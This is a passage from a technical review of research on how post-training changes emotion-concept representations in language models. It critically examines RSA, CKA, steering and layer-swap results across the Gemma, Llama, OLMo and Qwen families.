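The depth of a peak also depends on where the text appears in the input. Bogdan added about 100 words of unrelated filler after each short text and took the hidden state at the last word. The probes could still recover information about the opening words, but it was clearest in deeper layers than without the filler. Putting the filler before the text had almost no effect. Two studies of the same model could therefore find the same concept at different depths if one took its vectors at the concept's own word and the other at the end of a long passage.

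## What instruction tuning changes in concept structure

A base model and its instruct version have the same depth and width, so comparing them avoids most of the difficulties of comparing model families. A researcher can give both versions the same texts, compare hidden states from the same layer, and attribute any difference to post-training.

Interpreting the RSA score between a base model and its instruction-tuned version requires two reference points. The noise ceiling is the score expected if post-training had changed nothing. Scores between model families show what to expect if another developer had trained the second model from scratch. With a ceiling of 0.99, a score of 0.90 would indicate a large change if models from different families scored 0.91, but a small one if they scored 0.50.

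Even a fair comparison of base and instruct models measures the effect of the developer's whole post-training pipeline. Jeong calls the difference between the two versions the effect of RLHF. But according to a note to the paper's list of models, some of the instruct models were trained with RLHF and others with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization, which trains on preferred and rejected responses without a reward model.

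### Base and instruct scores in six families

Jeong compared base and instruct versions in all six families, using the same 21 emotions and the same passages. The table shows the RSA score for each pair, with anisotropy and the standard deviation of the cosines between emotion vectors before and after post-training.

| Model | RSA score, base and instruct | Same layer in both | Anisotropy | Standard deviation of cosines |
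|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.985 | Yes | 0.532 → 0.491 | 0.097 → 0.093 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.975 | Yes | 0.830 → 0.848 | 0.127 → 0.130 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.950 | Yes | 0.642 → 0.680 | 0.096 → 0.106 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.922 | No | 0.854 → 0.808 | 0.123 → 0.118 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.918 | Yes | 0.649 → 0.627 | 0.104 → 0.103 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.190 | No | 0.997 → 0.982 | 0.333 → 0.165 |

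The first five scores average 0.950, although Jeong gives the mean as 0.927. Scores between instruct models from the same five lines average 0.834. Post-training therefore changed the arrangement of emotions much less than training a different model did.

The Llama models are a partial exception. The instruct version of Llama 3.2 3B is about as similar to the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B (0.919) as it is to its own base model (0.918). Post-training may have changed Llama 3.2 more than the other models, or the two Llama models may have been very similar to begin with, as their base versions already scored 0.910 with each other.

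The 0.910 score rose only to 0.919 after post-training, and Jeong reports a similar range and mean for base and instruct models across the five lines. These scores give no sign that post-training pushed every model towards one "assistant" arrangement of emotions, which should have made the instruct models agree with one another clearly more than the base models do.

Without a noise ceiling, we can't tell whether the gap between 0.918 and 0.985 reflects real differences in post-training. The high scores don't show that the measurement is precise, because both versions of a model receive the same few passages, which can raise their agreement. In SmolLM2, part of the gap may also come from the choice of layer.

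### The maturity hypothesis

Jeong proposes that post-training reorganises only immature representations, which would explain why Gemma 3 1B differs so much from the rest. Under this hypothesis, the other five base models had already learned a stable arrangement of emotions, so post-training did not reorganise it, while Gemma 3 1B acquired most of its arrangement during post-training. If the hypothesis is right, other very small base models will change a lot and larger ones will change little, however much post-training they receive.

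Besides the RSA score, Jeong cites a steering test that adds an emotion vector to a model's hidden states at five strengths and examines the resulting text. In the base version of Gemma 3 1B, weak steering produced empty output and strong steering produced a single word over and over. In the instruct version, weak steering produced coherent emotional text, and the output broke down only at the highest strengths. The instruct vectors clearly steer the model better. It is harder to say whether this is because post-training organised the model's representations of emotion, since the base and instruct tests added vectors at different layers.

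The same problem affects the score of 0.190. The base vectors come from layer 9 and the instruct vectors from layer 15, where the base model has no valid fp16 values. Training, depth and numerical stability all differ between the two sets of vectors, and any of them could have lowered the score.

The base model scores about as low with all the other models, so it is no more similar to its own instruct version than to a model from Meta or Alibaba. Its vectors may contain mostly numerical error, which Jeong acknowledges as a possible cause of its extreme values, or the model may have had a real but unusual arrangement that post-training replaced.

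It is also unclear what would count as an immature model. Jeong defines one as having high anisotropy and little variation in the cosines between its emotion vectors, and gives Gemma 3 1B base as the example. But the cosines vary more in that model than in any other, so it meets only half of the definition. Its anisotropy also changed the least in absolute terms, by 0.015, compared with 0.046 in SmolLM2. Proportionally, however, its distance from 1 changed the most, growing sixfold from 0.003 to 0.018. Anyone testing the hypothesis on a new model would first have to decide which of these measures defines maturity.

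Jeong presents the idea as a hypothesis because it rests on one model. The easiest test would be to extend the bfloat16 rerun that Jeong suggests to both versions of Gemma 3 1B and compare them at layer 9 and again at layer 15. If the two versions then scored above 0.9, there would be no exception to explain. If the base model's vectors proved stable but different, testing other base models of about a billion parameters would show whether the pattern is general or specific to this model.

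### A preregistered test on Gemma 2

Hollowell tested the effects of post-training by comparing base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. Hollowell recorded the predictions, and a minimum effect size for most measures, before extracting any vectors from five of the six models. The results for the sixth, the 27B base model, were already known. Hollowell settled some details of the tests after extracting the vectors but before grading the comparisons.

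The similarity matrices of the base and instruct versions agree at above 0.99 at every size, just below the noise ceiling of 0.9976.

The scores between base models and their instruct versions fell within the range of the scores between models of different sizes. Hollowell had predicted that a base model would match its own instruct version better than a model of another size. That seemed likely, because post-training starts from the base model's parameters, while models of different sizes share none. All nine scores are nearly equal, which may make any difference hard to detect. The shared stories may also determine so much of the arrangement that the origin of the parameters has little effect.

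The other measures use the principal components of the emotion vectors. The table shows the instruct value minus the base value for each size. Hollowell treated a mean change below the minimum effect size (the floor) as a null result.

| Measure | 2B | 9B | 27B | Mean | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of first component with pleasantness ratings | +0.054 | +0.062 | +0.052 | +0.056 | 0.15 |
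| Correlation of second component with arousal ratings | −0.136 | −0.023 | −0.089 | −0.083 | 0.15 |
| First component's share of variance (percentage points) | +0.27 | −0.69 | +0.54 | +0.04 | 1.0 |
| Second component's share of variance | −0.09 | −0.36 | −0.53 | −0.32 | 1.0 |
| Third component's share of variance | −0.20 | +0.38 | +0.29 | +0.15 | 1.0 |
| Mean cosine of nine close pairs of emotions | +0.001 | 0.000 | +0.006 | +0.002 | 0.03 |

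Hollowell expected post-training to raise the correlations with human ratings of both pleasantness and arousal. At every model size, the correlation with pleasantness rose and the correlation with arousal fell, but neither mean change exceeded the floor. The only preregistered measure to exceed its floor was a measure of stability across layers, and that result came from the last layer of the 27B base model.

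### Why "within the floor" doesn't mean "no change"

The floor of 0.15 comes from a formula for the standard error of a difference between two correlations. After the Fisher transformation, which makes the error of a correlation nearly independent of its size, the standard error for $n$ emotions is:

$$\mathrm{SE}(z_1 - z_2) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n-3}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{42}} \approx 0.22$$

The 42 in the denominator is the number of rated emotions, 45, minus 3. Multiplying the result by $1-r^2$, or 0.64, converts it back to a difference between correlations near 0.6. This gives about 0.14, which Hollowell rounded up to 0.15.

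Like the planned test of arousal and model size, the formula fails to account for both correlations using the same 45 emotions. Hollowell estimates that this makes the floor 6 to 15 times stricter.

To account for the models sharing the same set of emotions, Hollowell again resampled the emotions for all the models together. The 95 percent interval for the change in correlation was 0.030 to 0.091 for pleasantness and −0.129 to −0.045 for arousal, and neither includes zero. This analysis was not preregistered, but it suits the data better than the planned test, which gave p-values of 0.32 and 0.36.

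Post-training probably made the main emotion axis of these models match human pleasantness ratings more closely. The average correlation rose from 0.72 to 0.77, so the axis accounts for about 59 percent of the variance in the ratings, up from 51 percent. The increase is nearly the same with two other sets of human ratings, which cover 161 and 126 of the emotions. Some of the increase may come from the cleaning step, which differs slightly between the two versions.

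The fall in arousal is less certain. It shrinks from 0.083 to between 0.04 and 0.05 with the two larger sets of ratings, and it also depends on the layer. Hollowell's figures for layer 18 of the 2B models, one layer after the analysis layer, imply a fall of about 0.20, which is above the floor.

Post-training may have moved some of the information about arousal from the second component to the third, so the fall does not show that post-training removed it. In all six models, the two components together have a correlation of between 0.725 and 0.750 with the arousal ratings, while the part carried by the second component alone ranges from 0.363 to 0.668. At 9B and 27B, the second component's share of the variance fell and the third's rose, which is consistent with this explanation.

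### Cosine scores and Spearman scores

Hollowell's scores of more than 0.99 and Jeong's average of 0.950 don't show that post-training changed Gemma 2 less than it changed the other families, because they are different measures. Jeong's scores are Spearman correlations, while Hollowell's are cosines, which depend mostly on the most similar and most opposite pairs.

A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose five pairs of emotions have these similarities in a base model and its instruct version:

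| Pair | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Happy and joyful | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Proud and nervous | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Calm and guilty | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Hopeful and angry | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Blissful and desperate | −0.90 | −0.90 |

Both versions rank the two extreme pairs the same, but post-training has reversed the order of the three middle ones. The Spearman correlation is 0.6, while the cosine is 0.9998. The gap would normally be much smaller because real matrices have many intermediate values, but a matrix pair with a cosine of 0.99 could still have a Spearman correlation well below 0.99.

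A difference in the scores could also come from the two extraction pipelines, since Jeong's leaves more noise in each vector. Hollowell has released the emotion vectors for all six models, so anyone could compute Spearman scores from them, for all 171 emotions or only those Jeong used.

### Which emotions moved most

A high score over the whole matrix can hide a large change in a few concepts. If post-training rearranged only three of the 171 emotions, it would affect 507 of the 14,535 pairs, or 3.5 percent.

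Hollowell looked for such changes in each emotion's position on the first two principal components. After rotating the base model's positions to fit the instruct model's as closely as possible, Hollowell ranked all 171 emotions by how far they had moved. At every model size, "regretful" ranked in the top five, "guilty" in the top six and "remorseful" in the top thirteen. "Vindictive", "vengeful" and "spiteful" moved the most in the 27B model, but not in the smaller models.

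The full rankings for the 2B and 27B models have a Spearman correlation of 0.81, so post-training displaced largely the same emotions in both. This is despite Google DeepMind having trained the two base models differently.

Hollowell tested whether post-training moves self-conscious moral emotions more than others, using a list chosen in advance, and found no sign that it does (p = 0.81). Such an effect would be plausible for guilt and remorse, for example, because assistants may learn to apologise in a particular way. Only seven emotions on the list could be analysed, so the test could have missed even a large effect.

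Emotions with higher arousal ratings moved further, as did those whose names were easier to read from the first layer's vectors. But a model built from these properties at 2B predicted the 27B ranking poorly, with a correlation of 0.29, while the 2B ranking itself had a correlation of 0.79 with the 27B ranking over the same emotions. No one has explained why the ranking is consistent across sizes.

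The method may partly explain why the same emotions move most in all three model sizes. The positions use only the first two components, and a small change can rotate the second towards the third. Emotions with extreme values on the third component would then appear to move most, even if their similarities to other emotions had hardly changed. Since the emotions are arranged similarly in all three sizes, the same ones would stand out each time. Hollowell planned to measure how much displacement noise alone produces, but did not. Ranking the emotions by how much their rows in the full similarity matrix changed would avoid relying on two components.

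### Consistency across different kinds of text

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, asked whether base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 represent an emotion the same way in different kinds of writing. They extracted emotion directions from synthetic sentences, made by rewriting neutral sentences to express different emotions. Then they tested how well those directions and the distances between texts were reproduced in eight collections of human writing, including Reddit comments, news headlines, Hindi short stories and old German plays.

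The table gives three of their measures, averaged over layers. The cosine compares each emotion's average vector in human writing with its vector in the synthetic sentences. Stress is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding distances, divided by the sum of the squared distances, so 0 is a perfect match. The distance ratio is the average factor by which distances are stretched or shrunk, ideally 1.

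| Model and texts | Version | Cosine | Stress | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | Base | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | Instruct | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, other languages | Base | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, other languages | Instruct | 0.94 | 0.22 | 1.01 |
| OLMo 2, English | Base | 0.88 | 0.59 | 1.46 |
| OLMo 2, English | Instruct | 0.90 | 0.32 | Severe distortion in 47% of layers |
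| OLMo 2, other languages | Base | 0.83 | 0.61 | 1.35 |
| OLMo 2, other languages | Instruct | 0.89 | 0.43 | Severe distortion in 51% of layers |

In both families, the instruct model's emotion directions are more consistent across texts. Reichman and colleagues conclude that post-training improves this overall alignment but generally distorts the finer distances. Their evidence for the distortion is mixed. Stress, which measures this distortion, rose in Llama 3.1 but fell in OLMo 2. In one passage they write that it rose in OLMo 2, which contradicts both their table and a later passage. The values also vary widely, with the OLMo 2 base model's stress reported as 0.59 plus or minus 0.85.

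For Llama 3.1 on texts in other languages, the distance ratio moved closer to 1 while the stress increased. Both can happen because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average ratio. If post-training halves one distance and makes another 1.5 times as long, the average ratio is 1. The near-ideal ratio of 1.01 is therefore weak evidence that the distances improved.

These results are compatible with Jeong's score of 0.950 for the same Llama 3.1 models, because Jeong compares the base and instruct versions on one set of texts, while Reichman and colleagues compare two sets of texts within each version. Post-training could leave the arrangement in one kind of text almost unchanged and still alter how well it carries over to another. According to Hollowell, Reichman and colleagues directly compared base and instruct versions only once and found that the order of emotions along the main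 components was largely preserved. Post-training had no consistent effect on their linear probes, whose accuracy on English texts fell from 0.47 to 0.40 in Llama 3.1 and rose from 0.42 to 0.47 in OLMo 2.

### What an unchanged matrix can hide

Even if a base model and its instruct version had identical similarity matrices, post-training could have changed every emotion vector. Let $\bar{h}_c$ be the average hidden state for concept $c$ in the base model. Suppose post-training rotates all the averages by $Q$, multiplies them by a positive number $s$ and adds the same vector $b$ to each:

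$$\bar{h}'_c = sQ\bar{h}_c + b$$

Centring subtracts the mean over concepts. That mean contains $b$ too, so $b$ cancels and the new concept vector is $v'_c = sQv_c$. The cosine between two concepts is then:

$$\frac{v'_i \cdot v'_j}{\lVert v'_i\rVert\,\lVert v'_j\rVert} = \frac{s^2\,(Qv_i)\cdot(Qv_j)}{s^2\,\lVert Qv_i\rVert\,\lVert Qv_j\rVert} = \frac{v_i\cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

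The matrix is unchanged and the RSA score is exactly 1, but each part of the change could still affect behaviour. The vector $b$ might shift every hidden state slightly towards calm, whatever the text is about, and so make the model's replies calmer. A larger $s$ would strengthen emotional differences relative to everything else in the hidden state. A rotation would affect behaviour if later layers still decoded emotions from their old directions.

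Hollowell's alignment of the first two components needed a rotation of at most 2.2 degrees, but the vectors themselves could still have rotated. Each model's principal components are computed from its own vectors, so if post-training rotated all the vectors together, the components would rotate with them and each emotion would keep its position. The cosine between each emotion's base and instruct vectors at the same layer would check this directly.

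### Emotion readings from neutral dialogues

Hollowell tried to detect such changes by measuring how strongly each emotion vector is present in ordinary text. Sofroniew and colleagues had used a similar test to compare Claude before and after post-training. For each size of Gemma 2, Hollowell took the 171 emotion vectors from the instruct model and applied them to both the base and instruct models on the same 500 neutral dialogues.

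With $p_c$ as the vector for emotion $c$, $x_d$ as a model's average hidden state for dialogue $d$ and $N$ as the number of dialogues, the reading for an emotion is its average cosine with the dialogues:

$$r_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N}\frac{p_c\cdot x_d}{\lVert p_c\rVert\,\lVert x_d\rVert} = \frac{p_c}{\lVert p_c\rVert}\cdot m, \qquad m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N}\frac{x_d}{\lVert x_d\rVert}$$

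The 171 readings form the model's activation profile. Hollowell correlated the base and instruct profiles, first with the raw hidden states and then after subtracting each model's mean hidden state over the dialogues.

| Model | Correlation of profiles, raw | Correlation of profiles, centred |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.833 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | −0.121 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.999 | 0.954 |

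The high raw correlations do not establish that post-training changed almost nothing. In the formula, a whole profile depends on the dialogues only through $m$, which is close to the direction all the hidden states share. If post-training leaves this direction nearly unchanged, the profiles before and after it will agree whatever happens in individual dialogues.

The centred correlations suggest a much larger change, especially at 9B, but they are also hard to interpret. After centring, the hidden states sum to zero. If they all had the same length, $m$ would be exactly zero and every reading would vanish, so $m$ is nonzero only because their lengths differ between dialogues. Hollowell reports that centring shrinks the length of $m$ from about 0.94 to about 0.02, which is small enough for a few coordinates with unusually high variance to determine the result.

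At 9B, the negative correlation depended on one highly variable coordinate. Leaving it out raised the correlation from −0.121 to 0.77, and leaving out the 21 most variable coordinates raised it to 0.96. Removing 21 coordinates at random never had this effect in 200 attempts. The negative correlation therefore isn't evidence that post-training reversed the model's emotional reading of neutral text. A better test would correlate the base and instruct readings for each emotion across the 500 individual dialogues, to see whether the same dialogues score high in both.

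The raw profiles do show small shifts. In the 27B model, the readings that post-training lowered most include "nostalgic", "regretful", "remorseful", "guilty" and "self-critical". Those it raised most include "resigned", "docile", "indifferent" and "patient", but also "nervous" and "anxious". In a different calculation, "regretful", "remorseful" and "guilty" were also among the emotions that moved furthest on the two main components.

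The pattern in this list doesn't hold across models, which is a reason not to read it as a description of an assistant's character. The shifts at 27B correlate at only 0.23 with those at 2B and 0.17 with those at 9B. They are also unrelated to the shifts that Sofroniew and colleagues reported for Claude. For example, "reflective" was among the three largest increases in Claude but among the ten largest decreases in Gemma 2 27B. The comparison is loose because Sofroniew and colleagues used different prompts and read the hidden state at a different position, but it doesn't support the idea that post-training has one typical effect on a model's emotions.

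### Selecting structures or changing their use

Hollowell relates the stable matrices to the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed in 2026. On this view, a base model learns to represent many kinds of characters from its training text, and post-training selects one of them, the assistant. Post-training doesn't need to build new emotion concepts because the characters in the training text already required them. Jeong makes a similar connection to the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that post-training mostly exposes abilities that pretraining already produced. Its supporters point out that about 1,000 examples can be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

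Alternatively, post-training may keep the concepts but change how the model uses them. For example, it might weaken the link between a hidden state that represents anger and an angry reply. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 arrange emotions in similar ways but respond very differently to pressure, and the same could be true of a base model and its instruct version.

The base and instruct comparisons fit both readings, because selecting a persona and changing the use of a concept could each leave the similarity matrix as it was. They count against a third possibility, that post-training builds a new arrangement of emotions, at least in the eight pairs where the measurements are reliable enough to judge. The stability may not be specific to emotions. If post-training changes a model's parameters only slightly, it will probably preserve the arrangement of colours and animals just as well. Comparing emotions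 with concepts that post-training targets directly, such as harmful requests, would show whether some kinds of concepts change more than others.

Behavioural experiments could help separate the two interpretations. If post-training mainly selects a persona, a base model given a prompt that sets up a conversation with a helpful assistant should have much the same emotion readings as the instruct model and respond in much the same way. A researcher could then add the same anger vector to both models' hidden states. If the emotion readings matched but the vector changed the base model's replies far more than the instruct model's, post-training would have changed how the anger representation affects the model's replies.

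## Which layers and training stages change the representations

Researchers compare a base model with its instruct version at every layer to find where in the network a difference arose. To find which part of post-training caused it, they compare checkpoints from just before and just after one stage of training. A score comparing the base and instruct models at a single layer isn't enough to determine either.

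### Curves and grids

The simplest method scores each layer of the base model against the same layer of the instruct model, which gives a curve over depth. A researcher can also score every layer of one model against every layer of the other, which gives a grid. With $R_k$ as the base model's hidden states at layer $k$, $R'_l$ as the instruct model's at layer $l$, and $s$ as any similarity measure:

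$$c_l = s(R_l, R'_l), \qquad G_{kl} = s(R_k, R'_l)$$

For a 32-layer model, the grid has 1,024 scores, and the curve consists of the 32 on its diagonal. The grid helps when post-training moves an arrangement to a different layer. Suppose an arrangement forms at layer 12 in the base model and at layer 14 in the instruct model. The curve dips around those layers, as if the arrangement had changed. In the grid, the score for base layer 12 and instruct layer 14 stays high, which shows that the arrangement has only moved.

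A drop at some layer doesn't mean that post-training changed that layer's parameters, because the residual stream carries earlier changes forward. Let $h^l$ and $h'^l$ be a token's hidden states in the base and instruct models, $f_l$ and $f'_l$ the functions that compute what layer $l$ adds to them, and $\delta^l = h'^l - h^l$ the difference between them. Then:

$$\delta^l = \delta^{l-1} + \big[f'_l(h'^{l-1}) - f_l(h'^{l-1})\big] + \big[f_l(h'^{l-1}) - f_l(h^{l-1})\big]$$

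The bracket containing $f'_l$ is the effect of the layer's new parameters. The other bracket is the old layer's response to an input that earlier layers have already altered. If post-training changed only layer 1, every later layer would still receive a different input, and the curve could keep falling until the output. Identifying which layers are responsible requires an intervention, such as swapping layers between the two models.

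Similarity between base and tuned models can also fall and then recover across layers. An informal experiment in 2023 compared Llama 2 7B with its RLHF-trained chat version, using directions for behaviours such as sycophancy. Each direction was the average difference between hidden states for answers that showed the behaviour and answers that didn't. The cosine similarity between the base and chat directions started near 1 and declined with depth, but for some behaviours it climbed back to about 0.9 around layer 11. The experiment didn't align the two models' representations first, so a rotation of the whole representation space could also have lowered the cosines.

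### A drop near the output

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) computed the CKA at every layer between the base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B v0.1 and four sizes of OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 prompts from each of several benchmarks and averaged the hidden states over each prompt.

In the 64-layer OLMo 2 32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. This fall is small and 0.94 is still high, although Zhao and colleagues call the fall precipitous. However, CKA could miss larger changes along directions with little variance.

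The average hidden state moved by less than 1 unit in most layers but by more than 12 units within the last five. Absolute distance exaggerates this contrast because hidden states have much larger norms near the output, so even a shift of the same percentage at every layer would produce a jump at the end.

These results may not describe supervised fine-tuning alone. Zhao and colleagues write that they used the supervised fine-tuning checkpoints of OLMo 2, but their survey of models lists OLMo-2-Instruct as the product of supervised fine-tuning only. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo, also applied preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to its Instruct models. If Zhao and colleagues used those models, their curves show the combined effect of all three training stages.

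They also measured how far the parameters moved, using models they fine-tuned themselves on another dataset. In OLMo 2 13B, the attention parameters moved by about 0.05 in the early layers and by more than 0.10 in the last one. Across layers, this change had a correlation of −0.79 with the cosine similarity of the hidden states. Any two quantities that change steadily with depth will correlate strongly, so this is weak evidence that the parameter changes in a layer caused the drop in similarity there.

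### Testing whether the changed layers matter

Zhao and colleagues tested how the layers affect behaviour by swapping corresponding blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned models. In OLMo 2 13B, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, by 0.001. Swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by up to 0.003.

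These effects are too small to show which layers matter, because a change of 0.003 on 1,000 questions is three answers. Zhao and colleagues report that the middle layers do best across datasets and models, which gives the pattern somewhat more weight. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge the base model already has. A more informative test would measure something that post-training clearly changes, such as whether the model answers a question or continues it with more questions.

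In their other experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained only some of the layers, using LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. They divided each model into five equal groups of layers and placed the matrices in different groups, keeping their total size nearly constant. The table gives the resulting accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems.

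| Model | LoRA in all layers | Best reported placement | Worst reported placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.19 | Not given | 0.135 (last fifth) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.28 | 0.375 (second fifth) | Not given |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.27 | 0.30 (middle three-fifths) | 0.22 (first fifth) |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.29 | 0.32 (second and third fifths) | 0.25 (first fifth) |

The layers whose hidden states differ most after fine-tuning aren't the best to train. In the 1B model, training only the last fifth of the layers did worse than training the same number of parameters spread across all layers. One explanation is that later layers can use changes made in the middle layers, whereas changes in the last layers can affect only how the model turns finished hidden states into words.

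The gain of nearly 10 points in the 7B model is too large to be chance if it comes from the full GSM8K test set of about 1,300 problems. The gains of 3 points in the larger models could be chance, especially since Zhao and colleagues report the best of several placements. The best 7B result is higher than the best 13B and 32B results, though we would expect larger models to score higher. Something in the training or scoring may have lowered the larger models' results.

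Results were similar when Zhao and colleagues divided the model more finely, training one tenth of OLMo 2 13B at a time and testing it on ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements. Accuracy rose from 0.450 for the first tenth to 0.477 for the fifth, then fell to 0.382 for the last. They recommend training the layers between 20 and 80 percent of the model's depth, but the tenth from 70 to 80 percent scored only 0.422, below the first tenth. All these accuracies are below 0.5, the score expected from guessing if half the statements were toxic, so the differences may not reflect how well the model learned to recognise toxicity.

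The choice of which layers to train also affected how much the 13B model's existing predictions changed, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On prompts from an instruction-following benchmark, the base model's perplexity was 14.53. It rose to 14.54 after training middle layers, 14.65 after training the last fifth and 14.70 after training all layers. This order fits the idea that changes near the output disturb existing predictions more, but even the largest increase is about 1 percent.

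### Emotion concepts by thirds of the network

Zhao and colleagues compared whole prompts, so their curves mix changes in concepts with changes in everything else the hidden states represent. Hollowell compared the 171 emotion vectors in base and instruct Gemma 2 models layer by layer. At each layer, the perturbation is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the off-diagonal entries of the two models' similarity matrices, so it is 0 if post-training leaves the pattern of similarities unchanged. The table shows the average perturbation for each third of each model's layers.

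| Model | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.0042 | 0.0055 | 0.0075 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0034 | 0.0055 | 0.0073 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.0100 | 0.0142 | 0.0213 |
| Gemma 2 27B without its last two layers | 0.0100 | 0.0142 | 0.0043 |

Perturbation rises with depth at every model size but remains tiny. In the last third of the 2B model's layers, the matrices still correlate at more than 0.99. Hollowell did not preregister this analysis, and some of the perturbation is probably sampling noise.

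In the 27B model, the late rise comes entirely from the last two layers. Perturbation is 0.0056 at layer 43, 0.0882 at layer 44 and 0.1755 at layer 45, the final one. Without those two layers, the late third changes less than either of the other two thirds. Hollowell doesn't report results without the last two layers for the 2B and 9B models, so their late rise could also come from a few layers at the end.

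At 27B, the base model's arrangement shifts sharply near the output, while the instruct model's shifts much less, so the large change between them shouldn't be read as something that post-training added. A score between two models is symmetrical and can't show which of them is unusual. Hollowell therefore correlated each model's own similarity matrices across seven layers from the second half of the network. The average correlation was 0.949 for the 27B base model and at least 0.992 for the other five models. Leaving out layer 45 raised the 27B base model's average to 0.994.

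The correlation with human pleasantness ratings shows the same contrast. In the 27B base model, it falls by 0.24 between layers 43 and 45, but in the instruct model it never declines. Post-training seems to have removed most of an irregularity in the base model's last layers rather than rearranged emotions there.

Hollowell confirmed the irregularity by extracting the vectors again with two different random seeds. The two new matrices for layer 45 correlated at only 0.895, so this layer is more sensitive than others to the choice of stories. Noise may therefore account for part of the perturbation there, though probably not most of it. No single coordinate explains the rest. The coordinate that changed most accounts for 13.8 percent of the change, and leaving it out made the layers agree less.

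A different measure does not rise steadily with depth. Hollowell took the emotion readings on neutral dialogues from the previous section and averaged the size of the shift between base and instruct models over all emotions.

| Model | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.0122 | 0.0131 | 0.0072 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0098 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.0135 | 0.0106 | 0.0152 |

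The emotions that shift most also differ between early and late layers. Hollowell split each model's layers into two groups at the depth that made the shifts within each group most similar. Shifts at different layers correlated at 0.53 to 0.65 on average within a group, and at −0.09 to 0.14 between groups. A list of the emotions that post-training strengthened or weakened therefore applies only to part of the network. The dividing point was layer 16 of 46 in the 27B model but layer 23 of 26 in the 2B model, and Hollowell doesn't treat its location as meaningful.

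### Why final layers can change while concepts stay the same

The final hidden state determines the next-token prediction, so it must differ wherever the base and instruct models predict different tokens. For example, after "What is the capital of France?", the instruct model predicts the start of an answer, while the base model may predict another question, even if both represent France and its capital identically in the middle layers.

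Zhao and colleagues tried to predict the next token directly from the hidden states at each layer. In OLMo 2 32B, accuracy was below 0.05 for the first 50 layers, then rose above 0.60 on MMLU within the last 14. They interpret the rise as a sign that task adaptation emerges late. But next-token information should become readable near the output of any language model, with or without fine-tuning, so the rise shows where the model prepares its output rather than where it learned to follow instructions.

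The effective number of directions along which prompts vary also drops sharply over roughly the last fifth of the network in both the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2, after staying high through the middle layers. When a few directions contain most of the variance, a change in how the model begins its reply can alter the similarity of every pair of prompts. CKA would then fall even if information about the prompts' content remained intact along directions with less variance.

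This may also explain why the late change is so small in the 2B and 9B Gemma models. Hollowell uses stories, and the base and instruct versions of a model should continue a half-finished story in much the same way. Many of Zhao and colleagues' prompts are questions or instructions, where post-training changes the expected continuation most. A researcher could test this explanation by comparing final hidden states only at tokens where the two versions make nearly the same prediction. If the drop in similarity disappeared, it would reflect output preparation, but if it remained, concepts or other content might have changed too.

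### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

To compare two kinds of training fairly, researchers should start both from the same checkpoint and use similar amounts of each. Few published models meet these conditions.

In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with RLVR, mainly in one line of 1.5-billion-parameter models. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to make R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and Nvidia then trained that model with a long run of RLVR to make Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B. Each pair of neighbouring checkpoints isolates one stage, but the two stages started from different models. RLVR may have changed the representations less because fine-tuning had already taught the model to write long chains of reasoning.

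The larger Qwen3 32B model wrote the texts, which were solutions to competition mathematics problems. Chan and colleagues used the hardest problems, for which they had only 32 correct solutions, and compared hidden states token by token. CKA scores across all pairs of layers dropped clearly after supervised fine-tuning but stayed high after RLVR.

They also measured how many nearest neighbours each token kept, using the version of the overlap that divides by all the neighbours found in either model. If $J$ is this overlap, the share of one model's neighbours that the other also has is:

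$$m = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

| Nearest neighbours considered | Overlap after fine-tuning | Approximate share kept | Overlap after RLVR | Approximate share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.052 | 10% | 0.455 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.068 | 13% | 0.484 | 65% |
| 50 | 0.132 | 23% | 0.577 | 73% |

RLVR preserved far more neighbourhoods than fine-tuning did, but it still replaced about a third of each token's ten nearest neighbours. Chan and colleagues conclude that RLVR preserves the global arrangement and reorganises the local one. The size of the local change is hard to judge without a noise ceiling. Many tokens in a long solution are nearly the same distance from one another, so even a slight change in the hidden states could reorder their neighbours.

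They call the local change irreversible because it remained after they trained both models further to produce embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole texts for tasks such as search. This shows only that one kind of further training didn't undo the change. Even two copies of the same starting model might end up with somewhat different neighbours if they were trained separately for embeddings.

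### How far each kind of training moves the coordinates

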